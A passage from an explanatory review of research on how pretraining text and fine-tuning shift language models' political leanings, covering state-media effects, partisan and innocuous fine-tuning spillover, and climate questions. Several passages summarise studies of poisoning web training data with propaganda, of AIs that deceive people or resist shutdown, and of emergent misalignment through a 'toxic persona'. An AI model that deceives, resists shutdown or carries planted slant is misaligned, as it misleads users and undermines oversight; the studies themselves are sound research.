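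win rate = questions on which the model with added text gave the more favourable answer / all questions

After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the new model had a win rate of almost 80 percent, meaning that its answers were more favourable to the government than the original model's in almost 80 percent of comparisons. The new model would win a comparison by calling the political system "somewhat authoritarian" where the original called it "authoritarian", although neither answer is favourable. A win rate of 50 percent means no difference. With 144 questions, the margin of error from chance alone is about 6.5 points either way, so the result is clearly above 50 percent. The true margin is probably wider, because many of the questions repeat one template with a different leader or institution.

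In some cases the difference was large. The original model answered yes when asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy. After training on 64,000 scripted articles, it called China "a democratic country". GPT-4o also rated the answers individually, and rated more of them as favorable to China after the scripted training.

All three sets of text made the answers more favourable to the government, including the ordinary web documents, but the scripted articles had the strongest effect. Without the control texts, Waight and colleagues would have attributed the whole change to government scripts, when part of it came from adding Chinese text of any kind. People who write in Chinese may write more favourably about China on average than people who write in English. State influence could also have reached the control texts, because censorship removes criticism from ordinary websites and the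 similarity test can't detect missing criticism. If so, the gap between scripted and ordinary text understates the state's total influence.

The other newspaper articles are the closest comparison, since they cover similar topics in similar papers, but the scripts may have worked partly because they repeated the same wording. Waight and colleagues expect institutions to have the most influence when they phrase their main ideas consistently, which makes the wording easy for a model to learn. A thousand articles making the same argument in different words might have had less effect.

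### The language of the question

The effect depended heavily on the language of the questions. It was strongest in Chinese, weaker but still substantial in Japanese, weaker again in Korean, and weakest in English. Japanese shares many written characters, and therefore many tokens, with Chinese, so training on one also changes how the model handles the other. Answers about countries other than China changed much less.

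This gave Waight and colleagues a way to test commercial models without access to their training text. If state media had influenced those models, their answers about China should be more favourable in Chinese than in English. In study 4 they put the same questions to GPT-3.5 in both languages, and translated the answers so that nine human judges would not know which language each came from. The judges chose the answer to the Chinese-language question as more favourable to China 75 percent of the time. For questions not about China, the figure was 53 percent, close to chance.

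With model graders in place of people, the gap also appeared in GPT-4o and two versions of Claude. It was wider in the larger models, at 88 percent for Claude Opus and 69 percent for the smaller Claude Sonnet. Several models also gave more favorable answers about Russia and North Korea when asked in Chinese. The result was the same in Study 5, which used 952 questions from real people that mentioned Xi Jinping or the Communist Party. In a sample of 98 Chinese-language ChatGPT conversations about Chinese politics, users asked for a piece of writing, such as a school essay, in 46, so a slant in the answers can end up in text under a user's name.

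In Study 6, Waight and colleagues tested whether the pattern holds outside China. They chose 37 countries, including Vietnam, Turkmenistan and Finland, that are each home to at least 70 percent of the world's speakers of their national language, so the national press supplies much of what a model can read in that language. They asked about each country, its institutions and its leaders in both the national language and English, and compared the results with the country's score on the World Press Freedom Index. The less free the press, the more the answers in the national language favoured the government. Answers about the United States and China did not follow this pattern, so the result isn't just due to some languages producing more favourable answers about every country.

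Still, this is a correlation across 37 countries, and only ten of them are in the index's two lowest categories. Countries without a free press also differ from the others in many other ways, including how much text their people put online. Part of the pattern may also come from the freest countries, where some models were more critical of the government in the national language than in English. Waight and colleagues point to research suggesting that competing news outlets publish more negative news, and a model could learn to be more critical from that coverage.

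In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) show why the language matters so much. They searched a large open web collection for pages from state media, which they define to include independent public broadcasters such as the BBC. State media made up only 0.19 percent of English pages in 2025, but 17.8 percent of Uyghur pages. More than half of those Uyghur state media pages came from outlets under government control. If a model were trained on this collection, state media would make up a much larger share of its Uyghur training data than of its English data.

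In English, however, the share of state-media pages from controlled outlets rose from 39 percent in 2013 to 93 percent in 2025. Li and colleagues attribute the most recent jump mainly to independent publishers blocking web crawlers, rather than to governments publishing more. They applied the 2025 control ratings to every year, but the 2022 ratings give a similar rise, from 33 to 82 percent.

Waight and colleagues believe the influence they found was so far unintended, because the Chinese government wrote its scripts for newspaper readers. They worry that governments will now also start writing for models. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* that outsiders could plausibly get text of their choosing into web training data. However, later tuning removed most of the text's effect in the larger of their small models.

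Some developers already filter their training text for this reason. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes an open model whose makers remove Russian state propaganda and take extra care with subjects such as gay rights, on which Russian law suppresses one side. They argue that Russian web pages on these subjects reflect what people may legally write rather than what they think. The argument is reasonable, but it leaves the developer to decide which political text to exclude.

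### Direction, amount and persistence

If training text decides a model's politics, opposite texts should move copies of a model in opposite directions. Feng and colleagues found roughly this. Study 3 can't test it, because none of its three sets was critical of the Chinese government. Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues (2026) ran a more recent test with larger models in *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates*. They trained some copies of two Qwen3 models on 52,304 Wikipedia articles and others on articles about the same subjects from Grokipedia, the rival encyclopedia from Musk's xAI. Other researchers have found Grokipedia to be further to the right than Wikipedia.

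Elbouanani and colleagues call this step fine-tuning, but the added text was encyclopedia articles rather than model answers to questions. They then had simulated users with different politics argue with each copy over five turns, and recorded how often the copy accepted a user's argument. After Wikipedia, the smaller model was 13.1 percentage points more likely to accept an argument from a left-wing user than from a right-wing one. After Grokipedia, it was 1.2 points less likely. For the larger model, the gap was 8.6 points after Wikipedia and 0.1 after Grokipedia. Both models moved in the expected direction, but Grokipedia left them treating the two sides about evenly rather than clearly favoring the right. The experiment measured which users a model agrees with, which is related to the model's own stances but distinct from them.

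The evidence on the amount of text fits the claim less well. Feng and colleagues found that adding more text had little extra effect. In study 3, the first 6,400 scripted articles produced a win rate of almost 80 percent, so ten times as much text could add little more than 20 points before the rate reached its maximum of 100. A win rate also measures only which answer is more favourable, not by how much, so it could level off while the answers kept changing.

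The small amount of text needed is more surprising. The researchers cut each example to at most 512 tokens, so the 6,400 articles totaled at most 3.3 million tokens. Llama 2 had already trained on about two trillion tokens, so the articles added less than two parts in a million. That should have changed almost nothing if a text's influence depended only on its share of the total.

Two features of the experiment probably explain this result. Llama 2 had been trained on so little Chinese that there was little other text to offset the new articles. The new articles also came last in training, and later text tends to overwrite what a model learned earlier. Waight and colleagues acknowledge this, and say they don't know how closely their experiment resembles the training of a commercial model. They got similar results with Llama 3.1 8B, a newer but smaller model, so the finding isn't limited to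 Llama 2. But the scripted articles came last in that experiment too.

The models that Tice and colleagues trained from scratch show how much timing can matter. They added text about AI systems, not politics, which made up about 1 percent of the total. Some models were trained on stories and articles in which AIs behave well, and others on text in which AIs deceive people or resist being shut down. Tice and colleagues then asked the models what an AI assistant should do in such situations. The model trained without the added text chose the bad option 45 percent of the time. Text about well-behaved AIs cut this to 9 percent, while text about badly behaved ones raised it only to 51 percent. Adding the good examples only during the last tenth of pretraining produced most of the benefit. If political text works similarly, the ratios of left-leaning to right-leaning documents that Ceron and colleagues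 counted can't predict how strongly a model will lean, because they don't account for when each document appeared in training.

Whether the effect lasts depends on later training. The pro-government shift in study 3 survived the English fine-tuning. It shrank when Waight and colleagues translated the same instructions into Chinese, even though the instructions weren't written to change the model's politics. A commercial developer uses far more than 6,706 examples and often chooses some of them to control how the model discusses politics.

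Tice and colleagues followed a developer's procedure more closely, training their models on more than two million example conversations and then applying preference tuning. The model that had read the good examples still behaved better than the ordinary model after this training. When told to be helpful, honest and harmless, it chose the bad option 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the ordinary model. But the model that had read about badly behaved AIs also behaved better than the ordinary one after the later training, although it had been slightly worse before. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model that has seen more of an unwanted behaviour may be easier to train out of it. If the same is true of politics, extra partisan articles in pretraining could leave a chatbot less partisan once its developer has trained it to be neutral.

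## Experiments that fine-tune a model on one subject

Unlike pretraining text, fine-tuning examples are written as the model's own answers to a user, so slanted examples directly train the model to give slanted answers. Fine-tuning also takes little compute, so researchers can make left-leaning, right-leaning and neutral copies of the same model and compare them.

### Making a model partisan on purpose

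Researchers began by deliberately giving models a political lean. In *The political preferences of LLMs*, Rozado (2024) moved models to chosen places on the political spectrum with "only modest amounts of politically aligned data". Rozado later compared two such models, LeftwingGPT and RightwingGPT, with commercial chatbots and found that they scored closer to the extremes than any other model. Their policy recommendations, tone about politicians and quiz answers all leaned the intended way. RightwingGPT's vocabulary was only slightly closer to that of Republicans in Congress than to that of Democrats, so a model can adopt a party's positions without using much of its language.

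*PoliTune* (Agiza, Mostagir and Reda, 2024) fine-tuned two models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, on data built from partisan social media posts, and both moved in the intended direction. The data came from 9,000 posts on Truth Social, a network with a conservative audience, and 11,000 from left-leaning political forums on Reddit. A larger model, Llama 3 70B, discarded the poor posts and wrote an instruction that each remaining post could answer. For a second version of the data, it wrote two answers to each instruction, one on the desired side and one against it, which produced 2,800 right-leaning and 2,300 left-leaning pairs for preference tuning. Training on text without instructions worked poorly, so partisan text seems to have more effect when it takes the form of an answer. However, the tests stayed close to the training material. Apart from a political quiz, they consisted of direct questions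 about the Republican Party, Donald Trump, Bernie Sanders and the model's own ideology.

In *How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?*, Chen, He and colleagues (2024) tested whether fine-tuning a model on one political topic shifts its answers on others. They had GPT-4 write about 6,000 questions on six topics (crime and guns, the economy, gender, immigration, race and science), with a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer to each. They then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 7B on about 1,000 answers from one side of one topic, after removing questions that touched on any of the other five. GPT-4 labelled the models' new answers as left (−1), neutral (0) or right (+1), and each model's score was the average of its labels.

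GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 both moved toward the politics of their training answers on most topics, including topics absent from that training. GPT-3.5 leaned strongly right on science after training on right-leaning answers about race. Llama 2 needed fewer examples than GPT-3.5. After 100 left-leaning answers about gender, its scores on race and the economy came close to −1, the left end of the scale. A hundred right-leaning answers moved it clearly to the right on those two topics but hardly at all on immigration. Chen and colleagues also mixed 1,000 partisan answers with 52,000 ordinary instructions and answers, and Llama 2 still shifted substantially.

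These scores probably exaggerate how partisan the models would be in normal use, because the test prompt asked for an answer with "a distinct political ideology", which could be left, right or neutral. GPT-4 also wrote the training answers and graded the results, so it might have recognised its own partisan phrases. Chen and colleagues checked for this by giving the models the Political Compass questionnaire and scoring the answers with the questionnaire's own method. The models shifted in the same directions.

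### Two hundred economics answers

The training answers in all these experiments were openly political. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat, 2026) instead used examples that a company might choose without thinking of them as political.

The main training sets used 200 technical questions about economics. For each question, Claude Opus 4 wrote a right-leaning, a left-leaning and a balanced answer. For a question about what determines the best tax base, its right-leaning answer was to tax consumption, because taxes on capital discourage investment. Its left-leaning answer was to tax capital gains and wealth transfers, because capital is concentrated at the top. All the answers were in dry academic prose and didn't mention parties, politicians or culture-war subjects. Each example contained only a question and an answer, with no label for the school of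 economics.

Graham and colleagues fine-tuned a separate copy of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on each set, then asked the copies about subjects such as criminal justice, the environment, health, education and relationships. An unmodified GPT-4.1 served as the model grader and scored each answer from 0 (strongly right-leaning) to 1 (strongly left-leaning). The result for each subject is

shift = mean lean score after training − mean lean score before training

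A negative shift is a move to the right. On criminal justice, the original model averaged 0.65, somewhat left of the midpoint. After training on right-leaning economics, it averaged 0.33, a shift of 0.33 − 0.65 = −0.32, with a 95 percent interval from −0.42 to −0.22. The model went from leaning left on crime to leaning right by about the same amount, although its training did not include crime.

Scores on other subjects shifted by an average of −0.186 after fine-tuning on right-leaning economics answers and +0.168 after fine-tuning on left-leaning ones. On the environment, the shifts were −0.25 and +0.17. Even answers about everyday matters such as shopping moved, but answers about hobbies, games and practical skills changed very little (−0.02 and +0.05). The fine-tuning therefore didn't push scores in one direction regardless of the question.

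The lean score can shift without a change of stance on any policy. The grader had instructions to look for implicit signals, such as whether an answer stresses individual responsibility or social causes. An answer about a quarrel between friends could count as right-leaning because it stressed individual responsibility. In answers about criminal justice or the environment, such framing is closer to what most people mean by politics.

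### Business advice, HR and think tanks

Graham and colleagues also built fine-tuning sets that resemble the ones companies use. One had 62 questions about business and finance, such as whether to issue bonds or borrow from a bank. The right-leaning version produced a shift of −0.135 and the left-leaning version +0.131, roughly three quarters of the effect of the academic answers.

Another set contained 50 pieces of workplace advice in the style of an HR consultant. In one, the consultant warned that requiring everyone to return to the office five days a week falls hardest on carers and disabled employees. Training on the HR answers produced a shift of +0.152, about 90 percent of the effect of training on left-leaning economics, with a quarter as many examples. A company that wanted only an HR chatbot could end up with one that leans further left on criminal justice.

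Language models wrote almost all of this material. To test whether human writing has the same effect, Graham and colleagues collected published questions and answers from think tanks. Fine-tuning on 147 from the right-leaning Heritage Foundation, Cato Institute and Tax Foundation produced an average shift of −0.07, and fine-tuning on 92 from the left-leaning Economic Policy Institute and Center for American Progress produced +0.11. This is weaker evidence of spillover, because the texts were openly about policy and the left-leaning ones covered some of the test subjects. But it shows that the effect doesn't depend on text written by another model.

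### The balanced set

The model trained on balanced economics answers also moved to the right. It shifted by an average of −0.05 across the ten ideological subjects and by −0.11 on criminal justice. Graham and colleagues conclude that training on balanced economics answers still has right-leaning implications compared with the original model.

A simpler explanation is that the model moved towards the middle. GPT-4.1 started at about 0.58 on these subjects, so any training that taught it to set out both sides would bring its score closer to 0.50, which counts as a shift to the right. The balanced model ended at about 0.53, still slightly on the left. On new economics questions, it went from 0.54 to 0.50. On this explanation, the balanced answers taught the model a habit of balance, which spread to other subjects as partisanship did in the other copies. Training a right-leaning model on the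 same balanced answers would help distinguish between the two explanations. A habit of balance would move that model to the left, while right-leaning content would leave it where it was or push it further right.

### Country music and classical music

Music is further from politics than economics is. Graham and colleagues wrote 100 conversational questions about music, each with a right-coded and a left-coded answer. In the right-coded set, the speaker preferred country to hip-hop because country's storytelling and melodies "feel real". In the left-coded set, the speaker called hip-hop the most inventive genre of the past fifty years. Neither set mentioned parties, politicians or policies.

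These answers moved GPT-4.1 about as much as the economics answers did. The average shift over the ten ideological subjects was about −0.22 for the right-coded set and +0.15 for the left-coded set. The original model was closest to the Greens on the Wahl-O-Mat, an official German tool that matches voters to parties. After training on the country-music answers, it was closest to the AfD, the party furthest to the right in the German parliament, with 89 percent agreement.

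The answers expressed more than musical taste. When asked what to play for children, the right-coded speaker recommended "real songs with real instruments, and lyrics that aren't filthy". This is also a moral view, and it makes it easy to guess what else such a speaker might think. Six language models from different companies sorted the music answers and the options of a later test into left and right without seeing the original labels. Their choices matched those labels 92 percent of the time. This shows that the association is common among models, but not that people share it or that the stereotype is accurate.

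Another pair of training sets had a weaker link to politics. One had a musical snob defending classical music and the idea of good taste, and the other had a speaker who celebrated popular music and mocked the idea of good taste. Training on the popular-music answers moved the model left on all ten subjects. Training on the snob's answers moved it right on relationships (−0.19) but left on the environment (+0.08), and the average shift was near zero. Graham and colleagues point out that a snobbish music professor doesn't fit neatly into right-wing politics.

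### Showing examples without training

The original GPT-4.1 may already have associated right-leaning economics with right-leaning views on crime, in which case the training examples only had to bring out that association. Graham and colleagues tested this by few-shot prompting the original model. They put five of the training examples into its system prompt and told it to keep the same perspective and values on all topics, not just economics. They repeated this with five random selections of examples.

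On new economics questions, the examples produced most of the shift that fine-tuning did. Right-leaning examples moved the score by −0.21, compared with −0.26 for fine-tuning. On the other subjects, left-leaning examples had a much larger effect than right-leaning ones. Five left-leaning economics answers moved the score by about +0.15 on average, compared with +0.20 for fine-tuning. Five right-leaning answers moved it by only about −0.01, compared with −0.20 for fine-tuning, and on criminal justice they moved it slightly to the left.

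Graham and colleagues describe few-shot prompting as an easy way to preview the direction in which fine-tuning will move a model. It worked for the left-leaning economics answers but would have been misleading for the right-leaning ones. Someone who tried five right-leaning examples and saw no change might have gone on to train a model that leaned right on everything.

The comparison also can't show that training has an effect that examples in a prompt couldn't have. The prompt contained five examples, while fine-tuning used 200, each four times. A fairer comparison would put all 200 in the prompt.

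### How well the result holds up

GPT-4.1 was grading answers by copies of itself, so Graham and colleagues had three other models score the same answers. The shifts in these new scores across all the models and subjects correlated with the original shifts at 0.98 or higher, but the sizes differed. GPT-4o's scores gave an average shift of −0.14 after training on right-leaning economics and +0.24 after left-leaning economics, while Claude Sonnet 5's gave −0.21 and +0.15. The direction of the shifts is therefore well supported, but which side appears to move a model more could depend on the grader.

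Three further tests needed no grader. The first was a forced-choice test, in which the model picked a left-leaning or a right-leaning answer to each of 159 questions. The second was the Political Compass, where −10 is furthest left. The third was OpinionsQA, which has 1,506 questions from Pew Research Center surveys. Its score is how much closer the model's answers are to Democrats' answers than to Republicans'.

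| Economics answers used for training | Average shift on ten subjects | Left-leaning option chosen | Political Compass, economic | OpinionsQA, Democrats minus Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original GPT-4.1) | – | 70% | −8.38 | +0.047 |
| Left-leaning | +0.20 | 86% | −10.00 | +0.072 |
| Balanced | −0.05 | 59% | −3.50 | +0.034 |
| Right-leaning | −0.20 | 42% | −4.00 | +0.008 |

In every test, training on left-leaning economics moved the model left and training on right-leaning economics moved it right. The changes on OpinionsQA, −0.039 and +0.025, are considerable compared with the original gap of 0.047, though they look very small beside the lean scores, which use a different scale. The gap nearly closed for the right-trained model because it moved closer to Republicans while staying just as close to Democrats, which is a milder change than switching sides.

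The forced-choice test also showed that some of the new answers were unstable. When Graham and colleagues reversed the order of the two options, the right-trained model changed its majority choice on 40 percent of the questions, compared with 18 percent for the original model and 4 percent for the left-trained one. Training on right-leaning economics seems to have weakened many of the model's left-leaning answers without replacing them with firm right-leaning ones.

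The effect was much smaller in Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google. Right-leaning economics shifted it by −0.04 and left-leaning economics by +0.09. Balanced economics shifted it by −0.06, further than the right-leaning set did, and left it at 0.52, almost exactly in the middle. This fits a learned habit of balance better than hidden right-leaning content in the balanced set. Graham and colleagues trained Gemma with LoRA and found that adding more parameters or training longer increased the shift, so the training method may partly explain the gap between the two models.

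Mixing in ordinary material reduced the political shift, but more for right-leaning economics than for left-leaning economics. Graham and colleagues retrained GPT-4.1 on the 200 economics answers mixed with 200 answers to everyday and programming questions. The average shift from right-leaning economics shrank from −0.20 to −0.02, and only two of the ten subjects still showed a clear change. The shift from left-leaning economics halved, to +0.10, and was still clear on all ten. Graham and colleagues suggest that right-leaning examples have to overcome the model's original lean, and so lose more of their effect when mixed with other material. Chen and colleagues found a large effect even with one partisan answer for about every fifty others, but their answers were openly political and their model was smaller and older.

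Graham and colleagues chose the test subjects by hand, so their average doesn't cover everything a user might ask about, and there could be shifts on subjects they didn't include. They also trained each version of GPT-4.1 only once. Their confidence intervals account for the choice of questions but not for random variation between training runs, which can matter with so few examples.

### Extreme answers

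Some of the fine-tuned models also gave extreme answers to leading questions. When fine-tuned on right-leaning economics, GPT-4.1 presented claims about inborn racial differences as if they were settled social science. When fine-tuned on left-leaning economics instead, it argued that redistributing power usually takes violence or the threat of it. The training answers contained nothing close to either view.

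A model grader scored the answers to 85 prompts about far-right views and 85 about far-left views, from 0 (nothing extreme) to 1. The original model scored 0.09 on the far-right prompts and 0.11 on the far-left ones. The left-trained model scored 0.17 and 0.37, as expected if it had moved left. But the right-trained model scored higher on the far-left prompts (0.31) than on the far-right ones (0.28). Even the balanced model scored 0.28 on the far-right prompts and 0.22 on the far-left ones.

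Part of the change was probably a general weakening of the training that makes GPT-4.1 decline or push back, since a shift to the right can't explain why a model becomes more willing to voice far-left views. Earlier researchers have found this weakening after fine-tuning on many kinds of material. The politics of the training data still had some effect. When Graham and colleagues repeated the far-right prompts with more answers to each, the right-trained model scored 0.40, the balanced one 0.29 and the left-trained one 0.12. The most extreme of the political models was the one trained on country music, which scored 0.65 in the first test.

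### Sports teams

If a preference for country music can move a model to the right, a preference for sports teams from the American South might too. Terry (2026) tested this in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* with Qwen2.5-32B, an open Chinese model. Terry fine-tuned one copy on 99 questions about its favourite sports team, each answered with the name of a Southern team, and another copy on 98 examples with teams from coastal states. Terry expected the Southern copy to become more conservative and the coastal copy more liberal.

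Terry then asked the models to answer nine political questions with a number from 0 to 9, such as how much they supported gay marriage, abortion, immigration or the right to bear arms. The original model put more than 95 percent of its probability on a single number for eight of the nine. After training, both copies spread their probability over several numbers, and in some cases the centre of that spread moved by several points. The answers of the two copies shifted in much the same way. Both gave more support to gun rights, a conservative position, and both supported abortion, a liberal one.

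Terry offers two explanations. The copies may simply have learned to express opinions, since the original model usually replies that an AI has no personal opinions, while every training example contains one. They may also have become less coherent. When Terry asked the Southern copy why it had rated its support for gay marriage at 1 out of 9, it defended the number in some replies, called marriage equality a human right in others, and said in one that the answer should have been 9.

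With only the Southern copy, Terry could have reported that Southern sports teams make a model support gun rights. The coastal copy showed that the teams were not the cause.

The music and sports experiments differ in too many ways for anyone to be sure why only one produced a political direction. The most obvious difference is that the music answers included reasons, with views on authenticity, decency and who gets to define good taste, while the sports answers only named a team. A team's name is also a poor guide to politics, because professional teams play mostly in large cities, and cities such as Atlanta and Houston vote Democratic.

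The team names don't describe a believable person either, since no fan has 99 favourite teams, many of them fierce rivals. All 100 country-music answers could have come from one person with settled tastes, but the team answers gave the model no single fan whose politics it could have picked up.

The choice of model and test could also explain part of the difference. Training on the music answers shifted Gemma by only −0.04 and +0.02. If Qwen responds as weakly as Gemma, a test of nine questions with one-digit answers could easily have missed an effect. Training Qwen on the music answers and GPT-4.1 on the team names would test this and would cost little.

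### What kind of person would write this?

Many researchers explain spillover by saying that the fine-tuning examples imply a certain kind of author. Pretraining text comes from millions of people, and a model predicts it better if it can infer what kind of person is writing. Someone who argues for lower taxes on capital is more likely than average to want longer prison sentences, and the model has learned such connections from the text. Fine-tuning on one-sided economics answers then makes the model write more like a person who would give those answers, even on other subjects.

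A simple calculation shows why a few hundred mild examples might be enough. Suppose a model treats its examples as the work of either a conservative or a progressive, and starts with odds of 1 to 4 that the author is the conservative. Suppose also that each economics answer is 1.1 times as likely to come from the conservative. (These numbers are invented.) After n answers, the odds are

odds = (1/4) × 1.1ⁿ

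After five answers, the odds against the progressive are about 0.4 to 1, so the progressive is still the better guess. After 200, the odds are almost 50 million to 1. Each answer is weak evidence, but all 200 together leave hardly any doubt. Training doesn't actually carry out this calculation, and the real shifts were only moderate. The calculation also doesn't explain why five left-leaning examples in a prompt had so much more effect than five right-leaning ones.

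The clearest sign that models can pick up an identity from harmless examples comes from a non-political experiment. As Terry recounts, Betley and colleagues trained a model in 2025 to give nineteenth-century names for birds, and it then behaved in other ways as if it were living in the nineteenth century. The training examples never mentioned the date, but a writer of that time would have used those names.

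More evidence comes from research on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, makes it behave badly in general. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes patterns in a model's internal activity that correspond to types of character, including a "toxic persona". Narrow training on wrong answers strengthened these patterns. Amplifying them increased the general bad behaviour and suppressing them reduced it, which is much better evidence that the patterns cause the behaviour than a correlation would be.

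These characters seem to come from pretraining. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, searched a million web documents for the text most closely linked to such patterns and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Strengthening individual patterns made well-behaved models misbehave in up to 62 percent of answers. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) gives evidence that the relevant pattern exists before any narrow training. If political characters work the same way, a model learns both conservative and progressive characters in pretraining, and fine-tuning on a small set of examples selects one of them.

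But that research is about harmful characters, and the political evidence is less direct. Graham and colleagues rewrote the economics answers in a chatbot's friendly tone, keeping every argument, and the average shifts fell to −0.13 and +0.16. If only the arguments mattered, the change in tone should have made no difference. A friendly chatbot's writing may suggest a particular kind of author less strongly than the writing of an academic with firm views. The result for the snobbish music professor also fits this explanation, since the model's answers moved in the mixed way one might expect from such a person, not steadily to the right.

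Some of the spillover may come from word associations rather than political views. Graham and colleagues asked their models to choose physical directions, such as which way to turn at a fork in the road. The original model chose right, clockwise or similar options 47 percent of the time. This rose to 54 percent after training on right-leaning economics and fell to 42 percent after training on left-leaning economics. These choices have no political content, so the most likely explanation is that training also strengthened links between words, including between the two meanings of "right".

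Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*, looked inside four small models for political spillover between topics. For each of Chen and colleagues' six topics, they trained a left-leaning and a right-leaning version of each model and recorded which neurons, the small units that make up a model, differed most between the two. About 4 percent of the neurons differed on all six topics. When they copied the activity of these neurons from a right-leaning version into the original model, its answers moved right on every topic. Copying the activity of neurons tied to a single topic mainly changed its answers on that topic.

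Zhang and colleagues then froze the general neurons so that right-leaning training could not change them. In Llama 3.1 8B, this reduced their measure of spillover from an average of 0.63 to 0.42, while freezing randomly chosen neurons didn't reduce it. So the general neurons account for part of the spillover from one topic to another, but about two thirds of it remained when they were frozen. One would expect a shared set of political neurons whether the model has inferred a type of person or has just learned that certain opinions go together.

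Graham and colleagues say the question of what causes the effect they found "remains unanswered". They propose looking for persona vectors, which are directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to character traits. The case for an inferred author would be much stronger if fine-tuning on right-leaning economics and fine-tuning on country music strengthened the same direction, and if suppressing it restored the model's original answers about crime and the environment.

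## Climate science, truth and political lean

The fine-tuning sets on economics, music and HR contained opinions. Climate science consists mostly of factual claims, so a model that repeats them may simply be right. Climate sceptics and climate scientists largely agree on how a model comes to repeat those claims, but disagree on whether it should.

### The sceptics' argument and a reply

Joe Nalven's *AI models and their “knowledge” of climate change*, a January 2026 post on climate scientist Judith Curry's blog, makes the sceptics' case. Nalven asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini what mainly drives climate change and how certain the answer is. All three gave the mainstream answer that the main driver is human activity, especially burning fossil fuels. He then gave each of them four documents that challenge this view, including a US Department of Energy report that Curry co-wrote and two documents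 of his own. All three chatbots adopted the documents' framing, but each would return to the mainstream answer in its next conversation.

Nalven concludes that a model will repeat any view it is trained on, and that its usual answer reflects "data corpus composition" rather than scientific consensus. With different training text, a model would learn that the universe sits on a turtle. Wikipedia, the US Environmental Protection Agency and environmental groups repeatedly state that 99 percent of scientists agree about climate change, while sceptics have written much less. Nalven leaves open whether the sceptics are right, and concedes that the test provides no evidence on that question.

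This is the absorption claim applied to climate, and it is roughly correct as an account of pretraining. But documents in a conversation change only the model's current input, so the test can't show where the usual answer came from. Much of Nalven's evidence about training is the chatbots' own explanations, which are unreliable. The make-up of the training text and scientific consensus are also compatible explanations, since the mainstream view dominates the text largely because most climate scientists reached it and published it.

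In *Consensus machines* (2025), an essay that the website Skeptical Science re-posted two months earlier, the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather describes almost the same mechanism and welcomes it. He adds that later training pushes models further towards the mainstream. When a chatbot looks things up, its answers also tend to move towards the views in its sources. Someone who googles a climate question can scroll down to a sceptic's blog, while a chatbot gives one answer, usually close to the conclusions of scientific journals and government reports. Hausfather hopes this will bring people back to a shared set of facts.

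The weakness of this reply is that the mechanism favours widely shared views, whether or not they are true. Chinese state media also made up part of the training text, and the models that Waight and colleagues tested became more favourable to the Chinese government. A chatbot's answer on the cause of warming is justified by the physical evidence that persuaded the scientists, not by how often people repeat their conclusion online.

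A model that followed expert consensus would not always side with the left. *From Delegates to Trustees* (2025) lists five areas of fairly stable expert consensus: the need to cut carbon emissions, the safety of genetically modified organisms, the benefits of free trade, water fluoridation and vaccination. Opposition to free trade and to genetically modified crops has often come from the left.

### Which parts of a climate question can evidence settle?

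The question "Is climate change a serious problem that we should act on?" combines several questions, and evidence can answer some of them better than others.

| Question | What evidence can settle | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Are humans causing the warming? | The answer, which is yes | Very little |
| How harmful will it be? | Likely ranges of warming and damage for a given amount of emissions | How much weight to give to unlikely disasters, or to people not yet born |
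| Who should pay? | Who emitted how much, and who can afford what | Whether past emissions or present wealth should decide |
| Should the government ban new petrol cars? | Likely effects on emissions, prices and the electricity grid | Whether the benefits are worth the costs and the loss of choice |

Nalven wants chatbots to make a similar separation. They would state with high confidence that carbon dioxide has risen by 50 percent since pre-industrial times, and with less confidence how warm 2100 will be. They would also treat the precautionary principle, the idea that uncertain dangers call for caution, as one way to approach risk among several. The last point is fair because no measurement can show how cautious a society should be. But the amount of warming is a factual matter even when it is uncertain. The UN's climate panel, the IPCC, estimates that doubling carbon dioxide would probably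 warm the planet by 2.5 to 4°C. A chatbot that gives this range is reporting evidence without taking a side on what anyone should do.

Nalven would have the US government use its purchasing power to require all this. (The Trump administration has proposed removing climate change from a federal framework on AI risks.) Developers would also have to include dissenting scientists' work in training text in proportion to its share of the peer-reviewed literature. That might change little, since very few peer-reviewed papers dispute that humans are causing global warming.

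Nalven accuses ChatGPT of mixing policy with fact, but the answer quoted as proof discusses only the causes of warming. People who test chatbots have provided clearer examples of the mixture. In *Political Plasticity* (2026), a study of how far prompts can push a model to the left or right, the left-leaning position on climate combined the claim that humans cause climate change with support for immediate government action. The right-leaning position combined the claim that the causes are natural with the view that climate rules hurt the economy. Neither position fits someone who accepts the science and opposes the rules. Global Witness' *Greenwashing and bothsidesism in AI chatbot answers about fossil fuels' role* faulted chatbots for understating fossil fuel companies' "complicity" in the climate crisis. The companies' emissions are a matter of fact, but calling the companies complicit is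 also a moral judgement.

Ordinary users often hold the combination of views that *Political Plasticity* left out. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) scripted climate conversations for users with different views. One of these users thinks humans probably play a big role in the warming, but worries about policies that hurt the economy. A chatbot could agree with this user about the science without commenting on the policies.

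Models may also keep their politics partly separate from their view of science. Graham and colleagues put Pew's survey questions to the models they had trained on economics and broke the results down by subject. On climate and the environment, the model trained on left-leaning answers was closer to Democrats than to Republicans by 0.09, and the one trained on right-leaning answers by 0.02. On trust in science, the two figures were 0.00 and −0.01. The economics training seems to have changed the models' environmental politics without changing their view of science. However, the two parties' voters may have answered the science questions so similarly that no model could have been much closer to one party's voters than to the other's.

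A model's stance on climate is a poor guide to its overall politics. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that a model's average lean can differ from its lean on a particular topic, including climate change.

### Training a model to prefer true statements

If the facts favour one side's politics, training a model on facts alone should move it towards that side. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues tested this in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (2024), using reward models, which score answers during preference tuning.

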